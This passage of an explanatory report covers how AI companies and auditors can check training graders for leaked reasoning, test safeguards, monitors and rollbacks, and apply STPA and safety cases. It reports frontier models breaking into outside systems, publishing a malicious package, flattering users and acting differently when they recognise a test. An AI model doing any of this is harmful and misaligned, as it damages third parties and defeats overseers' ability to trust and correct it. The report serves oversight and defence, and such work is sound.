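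METR agreed to investigate the four incidents independently, with access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks, but it does not appear to have published its findings by early December 2026. Its other publications don't replace the findings of that investigation. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's report, which covered events only up to July 15. METR (2026) scanned its own evaluations and said in August that it had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

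### How many episodes to check by hand

Redwood Research argues that Anthropic could have caught its largest leak cheaply. Somebody could have taken 100 random episodes, looked at exactly what the scoring program received, and checked whether it included the reasoning. If a fault affects a share *p* of episodes and each check is independent, the chance that *n* checks all miss it is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a fault affects 8% of episodes, the chance that a random sample of 100 episodes will include none with the fault is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 0.02%. If it affects only 0.01% of episodes, that chance rises to 0.9999¹⁰⁰, or about 99%.

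| Share of episodes affected | Chance that 100 checks miss the fault | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 0.02% | 36 |
| 1.5% | 22% | 199 |
| 0.01% | 99% | About 30,000 |

These figures assume that the checker draws episodes at random from the whole training run. But faults usually affect whole environments, because all the episodes in an environment share the same scoring code. According to a passage quoted in a comment on Redwood's post, Anthropic's leak affected only three areas: using a computer's graphical interface, office tasks and a small set of science and engineering environments. Suppose 8% of a company's environments leak, and the checker picks ten environments and reads ten episodes from each. The checker still reads 100 episodes but effectively makes only ten independent checks, so the chance of missing the fault rises to 0.92¹⁰, or 43%.

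The checker also has to recognize the fault. Redwood notes that the person reading the samples must know that the reasoning isn't supposed to be there. If a checker overlooks half of the faulty episodes, the chance of missing the 8% leak in 100 checks rises from 0.02% to 1.7%.

Knowing where to look can make a rare fault much easier to find. Suppose a leak affects 0.01% of all episodes in a training run, all within the last hundredth of the run. It then affects 1% of the episodes there, and 300 random checks of those episodes would find it about 95% of the time. Redwood suggests giving extra attention to especially influential parts of training, such as the end.

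Sampling was a poor way to find the unauthorized access. Only six of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first review involved it, so even a random sample of 10,000 would have missed all six nearly two-thirds of the time. But an engineer could have found the underlying fault by trying to open an outside web page from one of the affected machines.

### Changing only the reasoning

Redwood proposes a similarly direct test for leaks. An engineer takes a finished episode, changes the reasoning but not the actions or answer, and computes the reward again. If the reward isn't supposed to depend on the reasoning, it should stay the same.

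Suppose a model repairs a program correctly and writes in its reasoning, "I'll fix the rounding." The grader gives it 8 out of 10. An engineer then replaces that sentence with "I'll make it look fixed so that I get the points" and runs the grader again on the same repair. If the score drops to 5, the grader must have received the reasoning, or something derived from it.

Many graders give slightly different marks each time they grade the same episode, so the engineer has to know how much the marks vary when nothing has changed. If they have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, grading each version 50 times gives a difference between the averages with a standard error of 0.5 × √(2 ÷ 50) = 0.1 points. That is enough to detect a three-point drop easily, but reliably detecting a drop of 0.05 points would take about 1,570 gradings of each version. OpenAI's comparison of graders could also miss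 small effects, and Redwood thought the comparison could have missed an effect on 1% of the marks.

Engineers can run this test on every environment, so unlike with sampling, an environment that supplies 0.01% of the episodes gets the same check as the largest. The choice of replacement text matters because a grader might react only to certain statements, as in Redwood's example of a model that mentions wanting power. Engineers should therefore try several versions, including one with no reasoning and one that admits to cheating.

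The engineer can check for simple leaks even more quickly by putting a made-up word in the reasoning and searching for it in everything the grader receives. This check doesn't depend on how the grader reacts, but it would miss a leak if another program summarized the reasoning first and dropped the word.

### The checks in order

The company should first state the requirement so that a test can show whether it has been met. For example, "Changing the reasoning must never change the reward" is clearer than "Don't train on the reasoning", which leaves people to argue about whether a summary of the reasoning counts. For the cybersecurity exercises, Anthropic now asks that the test environment connect to nothing outside except the model, unless an exercise needs the internet. With Opus 4, engineers could hardly have tested for exposed reasoning when the company hadn't decided whether it was a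 mistake.

The next step is to make one person responsible for the requirement everywhere, including at outside partners, with the power to stop a run. Redwood guesses that many groups at Anthropic were building environments and that nobody was directly responsible for keeping the reasoning out of all the rewards. Divided responsibility is also a risk when one company writes the instructions for an exercise and another sets up the machines.

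The owner then needs an automatic test that blocks any environment failing it. Anthropic wants its partners to verify the network settings before every evaluation and to confirm that the exercise has a solution, since a model that can't finish a task is more likely to look for a way around its limits. Engineers should also check the test itself by deliberately leaking some reasoning in a copy of the environment and making sure the test catches the leak.

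People should still read a sample by hand, because an automatic test finds only the fault it was written for. A reader can notice that notes to "the reviewer" are strange even if nobody has written a test for them. The sample should cover every type of environment, the end of training and some warnings that reviewers have dismissed.

Finally, the company has to repeat the checks whenever somebody changes a grader, an environment or a partner's machines. It also has to run each new test on old training runs, as OpenAI did with its scan. Anthropic's largest leak affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 before it affected Mythos Preview. Redwood estimates that one person could have found it in those earlier models in a few hours, and that setting up a fairly reliable process for catching faulty environments before training would have taken a couple of weeks.

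## Judging whether an AI company knows its own system

A regulator, an auditor or a board member can't run all of these checks. They have to rely on people who know the system better than they do and who may have reasons to sound confident. But an overseer can ask the company to do things that are hard to do without working knowledge:

| Ask for | Good evidence | What only looks like it |
|---|---|---|
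| A current component list | Engineers trace real requests from start to finish, and every component they pass through is on the list | A diagram drawn for the last launch |
| A named owner for each safeguard | The owner can explain what it prevents and how it last failed, and can stop a release | A team name, a committee or a shared mailbox |
| A prediction of what a change will do | Dated figures written before the change and kept with the results, including the misses | An explanation written afterward, or "no impact expected" |
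| A live rollback | Real traffic returns to the previous version at a time the overseer picks | A written procedure, or a rehearsal on a test system |
| A planted fault found in time | An outsider picks the fault, and the team finds it before it could do serious harm | A fault the team chose itself, or one it found eventually |
| A task done without its usual expert | A colleague finishes it using only the records and tools | A document that the expert calls complete |

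The component list comes first because a company can't name an owner for a safeguard it has forgotten, or plan to roll it back.

### Inspecting an invented company

Dunmore is an invented company that trains its own model and sells it as an agent that pays invoices for small businesses. Its main safeguard is a payment hold. If a customer has never paid a certain bank account before, the payment waits until a person approves it. A second AI model monitors the agent and alerts an engineer if something looks wrong.

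Dunmore gives its auditor a list of 41 components. She picks 20 of yesterday's payments and has engineers trace each one. Three went through a translation service that isn't on the list, because a sales team added it in the spring. It runs on a supplier's machines, which are easy to overlook. When Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in spring 2026, the effort missed evaluations, especially those that outside partners ran. The auditor should also pick some unusual payments, since a random sample of 20 has about an 82% chance of missing a component that handles one payment in a hundred.

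When Dunmore asks who owns the payment hold, she gets two names, and each person thought the other approved changes to it. She makes one of them the owner. The owner also needs the authority to stop a release, or they could see the hold failing and be unable to act.

Dunmore is about to shorten the agent's system prompt to save money. At the auditor's request, the engineers first write down that they expect costs to fall by 8% to 12% and the payment hold to still stop about 3% of payments. In a canary release, costs fall by 10%, but the hold stops only 1%. The engineers had believed the hold compared account numbers itself, but for scanned invoices it depended on the agent to report new bank details. One of the deleted lines had told the agent to do so.

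The wrong prediction is still useful evidence, because the team noticed its mistake while few customers were affected. But one prediction doesn't show much, so the auditor should ask for a dozen. Most changes don't affect most measurements, so a team can usually be right by predicting no effect. She should choose changes that are meant to have an effect, and see whether the team predicts their effects better than an engineer from another department does.

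To test the rollback, the auditor picks a Tuesday morning and asks Dunmore to return 5% of customers to the previous model. The old model is running within six minutes, but it can't read the new one's notes about suppliers. A rehearsal on an empty test system wouldn't have revealed this. Stopping a model is easier than returning to an older one. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI can stop a model's output in research jobs within 35 seconds of an instruction, a claim an overseer can check with a stopwatch.

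Next, with the chief executive's consent, an engineer secretly switches off the payment hold for test accounts that the auditor controls. Banks send the payments out at 5 p.m. and can rarely get them back, so the team must notice by then. It finds the fault nine days later in a routine report. Dunmore adds an alert, and over the following months the team finds all ten newly planted faults. That is encouraging, but a team that finds only 74% of such faults would still find all ten about one time in twenty.

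Finally, the engineer who built the monitor goes on vacation, and a colleague tries to restore it on a spare machine. She may use an AI assistant, as long as Dunmore would still have access to the assistant in an emergency. The job normally takes two hours, but it takes her two days because the settings that control when to send an alert exist only on the engineer's laptop.

Nobody has tested whether companies that do well on such an inspection have fewer accidents. A company can also rehearse the tasks from its last inspection, so the auditor should vary them. A company's board can order the whole inspection, but a regulator may need new legal powers to demand a live rollback.

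### Searching for unsafe instructions and missing feedback

The auditor can only test for problems she thinks of. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, is a systematic way to look for others. It treats accidents as failures of control, which can happen even when every component works as its designers intended.

The analysts first list the losses they want to prevent, such as a customer's money going to a criminal. They then list the hazards, which are conditions that could lead to a loss. Next they map which people and programs give instructions to which others, and what information comes back. For each instruction, they consider four ways it could be unsafe.

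Suppose Dunmore's monitor can instruct the payment service to freeze a customer's payments. It might fail to send the instruction when it should, send it after the money has gone, freeze the wrong customer, or lift the freeze too soon. The analysts then ask how each of these could happen. The monitor might make the wrong decision or have bad information, the instruction might get lost, or the payment service might not carry it out. Dunmore's payment service never confirms a freeze, so if it drops the instruction, the monitor will continue to treat the money as safe.

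*The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Treynor Sloss, 2024) describes a 2021 outage that involved missing feedback. A Google program automatically reduced the computing quota of any service that seemed not to need all of it. The program received a usage figure for a critical service that was far too low, and calculated a quota well below what the service was using. It waited several weeks before applying the cut so that somebody could intervene, but it didn't notify anyone. Engineers had worked hard on how the program calculated quotas but knew much less about how it got its usage figures, an imbalance that Google has since found is common.

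Google also turned to STPA because error budgets don't suit losses that must never happen, such as privacy breaches. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) reports that Google's pilot took two engineers five months of part-time work. The pilot found defects, and finding them earlier would probably have let Google prevent at least four major incidents. Later analyses took some weeks of engineers' time each and found hundreds of ways things could go wrong. These are Google's own estimates, and hindsight makes it easier to conclude that a method would have prevented an incident.

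STPA takes time to learn. Google's trainers first used examples such as the crash of a Mars lander, but Google says employees couldn't see how these applied to software. Slides from SREcon (2025), a conference for reliability engineers, introduce it more simply. They describe it as a paper-and-pencil method and include a question for the audience about why someone would *not* roll back a service.

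Mylius applied STPA to a scenario in which an AI company uses an agent for research and wants to stop it from leaking confidential code. Mylius found causes that reviewers who looked only at the technology could easily miss. For example, staff might notice a leak but delay shutting the agent down because they are under pressure to finish the work or lack the authority. Or a command to clear the agent's memory might fail, with nothing to confirm whether the memory is empty.

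The study examined an invented deployment on paper, and Mylius acknowledges that other systematic methods might have found the same causes. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) adds that STPA needs adapting for AI because people often disagree about what counts as harm from an AI system, whereas everyone agrees that a plane crash is a loss. STPA also depends on an accurate map of the system. Dunmore's analysts would have left out the translation service if they had used Dunmore's list of 41 components.

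### Safety cases

Analysts use STPA to look for what could go wrong. In a safety case, a company argues that it has done enough to address those risks. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as an organized argument, able to withstand criticism, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting.

Dunmore's safety case might state that the agent is safe for paying invoices of up to $5,000. One supporting claim would be that no money goes to a new account without a person's approval. The planted-fault results would be evidence about that claim, and the nine-day delay would have refuted it. Safety cases and STPA work well together. Mylius shows how a company can link each claim to the unsafe instructions found with STPA, so that people know which parts of the argument to check again when a component changes.

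Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, distinguish four arguments an AI company could make for its model's safety: the model can't cause a catastrophe, the company's controls are strong enough to prevent one, the model is trustworthy despite being capable of harm, and credible AI advisers have judged it safe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggested that companies could rely on the first argument, inability, for the systems of that time. That argument has become harder to make about hacking, because models from several companies broke into real systems in 2026.

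In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for requiring structured safety documentation before a company continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. It describes full safety cases as a goal and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power is difficult.

A safety case can also become a paperwork exercise. After a Nimrod, a British military plane, was lost over Afghanistan in 2006, Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the people who prepared the plane's safety case had assumed it was safe anyway. An overseer should therefore ask who tried to refute the safety case and what they found.

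### What embedded evaluators can see

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that such tests miss what a model does inside the company before release. They also don't examine the company's own procedures, including whether its monitors cover every use of the model.

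Outside evaluators' access has improved during 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. But companies can still control what evaluators publish. METR (2026) discloses that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post about the model GPT-5.6 Sol.

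In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving access similar to an employee's. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings from their reports.

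Anthropic says it wants to close the gap between what evaluators understand about its systems and what the company understands. Closing that gap wouldn't help with things Anthropic doesn't know either. But requests from outsiders can lead a company to learn something new. Anthropic found the fourth of its cybersecurity incidents because it was collecting transcripts for METR.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and too little independence, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Gyges quotes METR's own statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The article came out a month before Anthropic announced its terms, but the point about authority still stands because METR can't order Anthropic to fix the problems it reports.

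OpenAI followed in November with four outside assessors:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will study whether training encourages models to undermine the company's controls, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far.
- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations.
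- Goodfire will analyze the insides of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the arrangements. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports criticism that the arrangements fall short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. According to Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards for such assessments yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

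*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, which bar Apollo from publishing what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. OpenAI can also request the removal of confidential information, though not just because a finding is unfavorable.

The limits on conversations matter a lot for judging working knowledge. Dunmore's auditor learned that nobody clearly owned the payment hold by asking two people the same question. An assessor who can speak only to approved employees could miss a gap like this, even with full access to the model. There is also no settled system for funding independent evaluation, as Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges.

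### What the laws require

These arrangements are voluntary, but some laws now require companies to disclose certain information. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describe the American ones:

| Law | Main duties | Dates | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 | Requires no outside audit |
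| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | From January 1, 2027 | Covers only developers with over $500 million in annual revenue; fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit | From the start of 2027; audits from 2028 | No audits for the first year |
| The EU's AI Act | Makers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess risks and report serious incidents | Since August 2025 | The code of practice that spells out the details is voluntary |

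In May 2026, OpenAI published a framework explaining how its practices fit the Californian law and the EU's code (OpenAI, 2026). Outsiders can use such a document to see what a company has promised. But an auditor who checks only whether the company kept its promises has no reason to ask for a live rollback if the company never promised one.

Reporting deadlines also have little effect on a company that doesn't notice its own incidents. Anthropic, for example, took about seven months to find its fourth incident. Many faults also aren't serious enough to report. The routing fault that made Claude's answers worse in 2025 probably wouldn't count as a critical safety incident, although it showed a lot about how well Anthropic knew its system.

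### When well-known people leave

Outsiders do hear when prominent employees leave. In May 2024, OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and Jan Leike left the company. They had led its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems, and OpenAI then disbanded the team. That August, Fortune reported former researcher Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate that nearly half of the staff working on the long-term risks of powerful AI had left. In September, chief technology officer Mira Murati and two senior research leaders announced their departures on the same day.

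These reports don't show that OpenAI lost knowledge it needed to run its systems. The people who left may have trained their successors, and a research leader may never have operated the service. An overseer should ask which safeguards each departing person owned and who owns them now, then have the new owner do a task that used to require the person who left.

### Whether good practice is enough

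A company could pass every test in the inspection without knowing how its model produces answers. Some people would say this is fine. Organizations have always run systems that nobody fully understands. Doctors used general anesthetics for well over a century without a complete account of how they work, watching the patient closely and adjusting the dose. On this view, a company can deploy a poorly understood model safely if it limits what the model can do, watches the results and corrects mistakes.

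The argument is strong when people can see failures and reverse the harm, past experience is a good guide to the future, and the model doesn't adapt to its tests. Each of these conditions is less certain for frontier AI than for most software.

People notice some failures quickly, as OpenAI did when GPT-4o flattered its users. Other failures can go unnoticed while they cause damage, and two of the organizations that Claude broke into didn't know about the break-ins when Anthropic contacted them. Planted faults help with such failures because they show how many of a certain kind the company would miss.

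A rollback doesn't undo what the new version has already done. In the Mythos 5 incident, the model published a malicious software package, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic reports that one of those systems leaked passwords or keys, which the model used to get into a security company's database. Deleting the package afterward couldn't make that data private again. A company can sometimes design its system so that harm is reversible. For example, if Dunmore held every payment for a day, it would have time to cancel the bad ones.

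Past experience is a weaker guide when each new model can do things that the last one couldn't. Anthropic's pre-release audits gave no warning of misbehavior as serious as that in these incidents. The company had never tested a model on a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and couldn't be solved within its limits. It has since added such tests but expects other gaps remain.

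Unlike a database, a language model may behave differently if it recognizes a test, and this is the hardest possibility to rule out. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so the 30% could be higher or lower than the rate in a real system. Mythos 5 was also more willing to admit that it might have caused harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers.

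Good practice can therefore be enough when limits outside the model make its mistakes visible and reversible. Dunmore could compare account numbers in ordinary code, so that the payment hold no longer depends on the agent, and would then need to know much less about the agent. A company whose agents write the code for its safeguards would have trouble arguing that good practice is enough.

### Normal accidents and high-reliability organizations

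The sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that good practice can ever be enough for some technologies. *Normal Accidents* (1984), which he wrote after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, argues that serious accidents are inevitable, though they may be rare, in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity lets small failures combine in ways that nobody expects, and tight coupling lets trouble spread before people can work out what is happening.

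Extra safeguards don't necessarily help, because they make the system more complex. During the recovery from the AWS outage of October 2025, for example, automatic health checks removed working machines. Managers also face a conflict, because tight coupling requires people to follow fixed procedures at once, while complexity requires people on the spot to use their own judgment. Perrow concluded that society should abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons and restrict some other technologies.

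Researchers at Berkeley replied by studying organizations that seemed to avoid the accidents Perrow's theory predicts. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts describe US Navy aircraft carriers, where planes land within a minute or so of one another on a crowded deck. The crew trains constantly, several people watch each landing, and even junior sailors can stop a landing if they see danger. The Navy manages this even though crew members keep rotating to other posts, so constant training can preserve working knowledge despite frequent turnover.

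Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. He expected it to favor the optimists, but found a series of alarming near misses and concluded that Perrow's theory explained them better. Some of the near misses had stayed hidden because people had reasons not to report them.

Aircraft carriers are a better guide to running an AI service than to releasing a new kind of model. Their crews repeat the same operations thousands of times with equipment that changes slowly, while AI companies replace their most important component every few months. The Navy's engineers can also explain how a plane flies, so its crews don't have to make up for a lack of mechanistic understanding.

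### The case for requiring mechanistic understanding

A model may behave differently when it recognizes a test, so some people want companies to show what happens inside it as well as how it behaves. If researchers could tell from a model's internal activity whether it had classified a situation as real, they wouldn't have to rely on what it wrote.

AI companies can't yet reliably explain a model's behavior from its internal activity. When Anthropic examined the internal activity of Mythos 5, it found only weak evidence that the model was less sure of some of its statements than it sounded. If regulators required a full mechanistic account before release, they would in effect ban every current frontier model. Such an account also wouldn't have prevented many of the faults in deployed services. For example, a router sent requests to the wrong servers while the model itself was working normally.

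A company should have to provide evidence from inside its model, or give the model less power, only where its safety case depends on a claim that tests of behavior can't settle, such as that the model isn't hiding a goal. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, and the team that could only talk to the model failed. The successful teams relied partly on the training data, so the result doesn't show that internal analysis is enough. But an overseer could ask a company's researchers to find a planted fault in the same way before accepting their claims about a new model.
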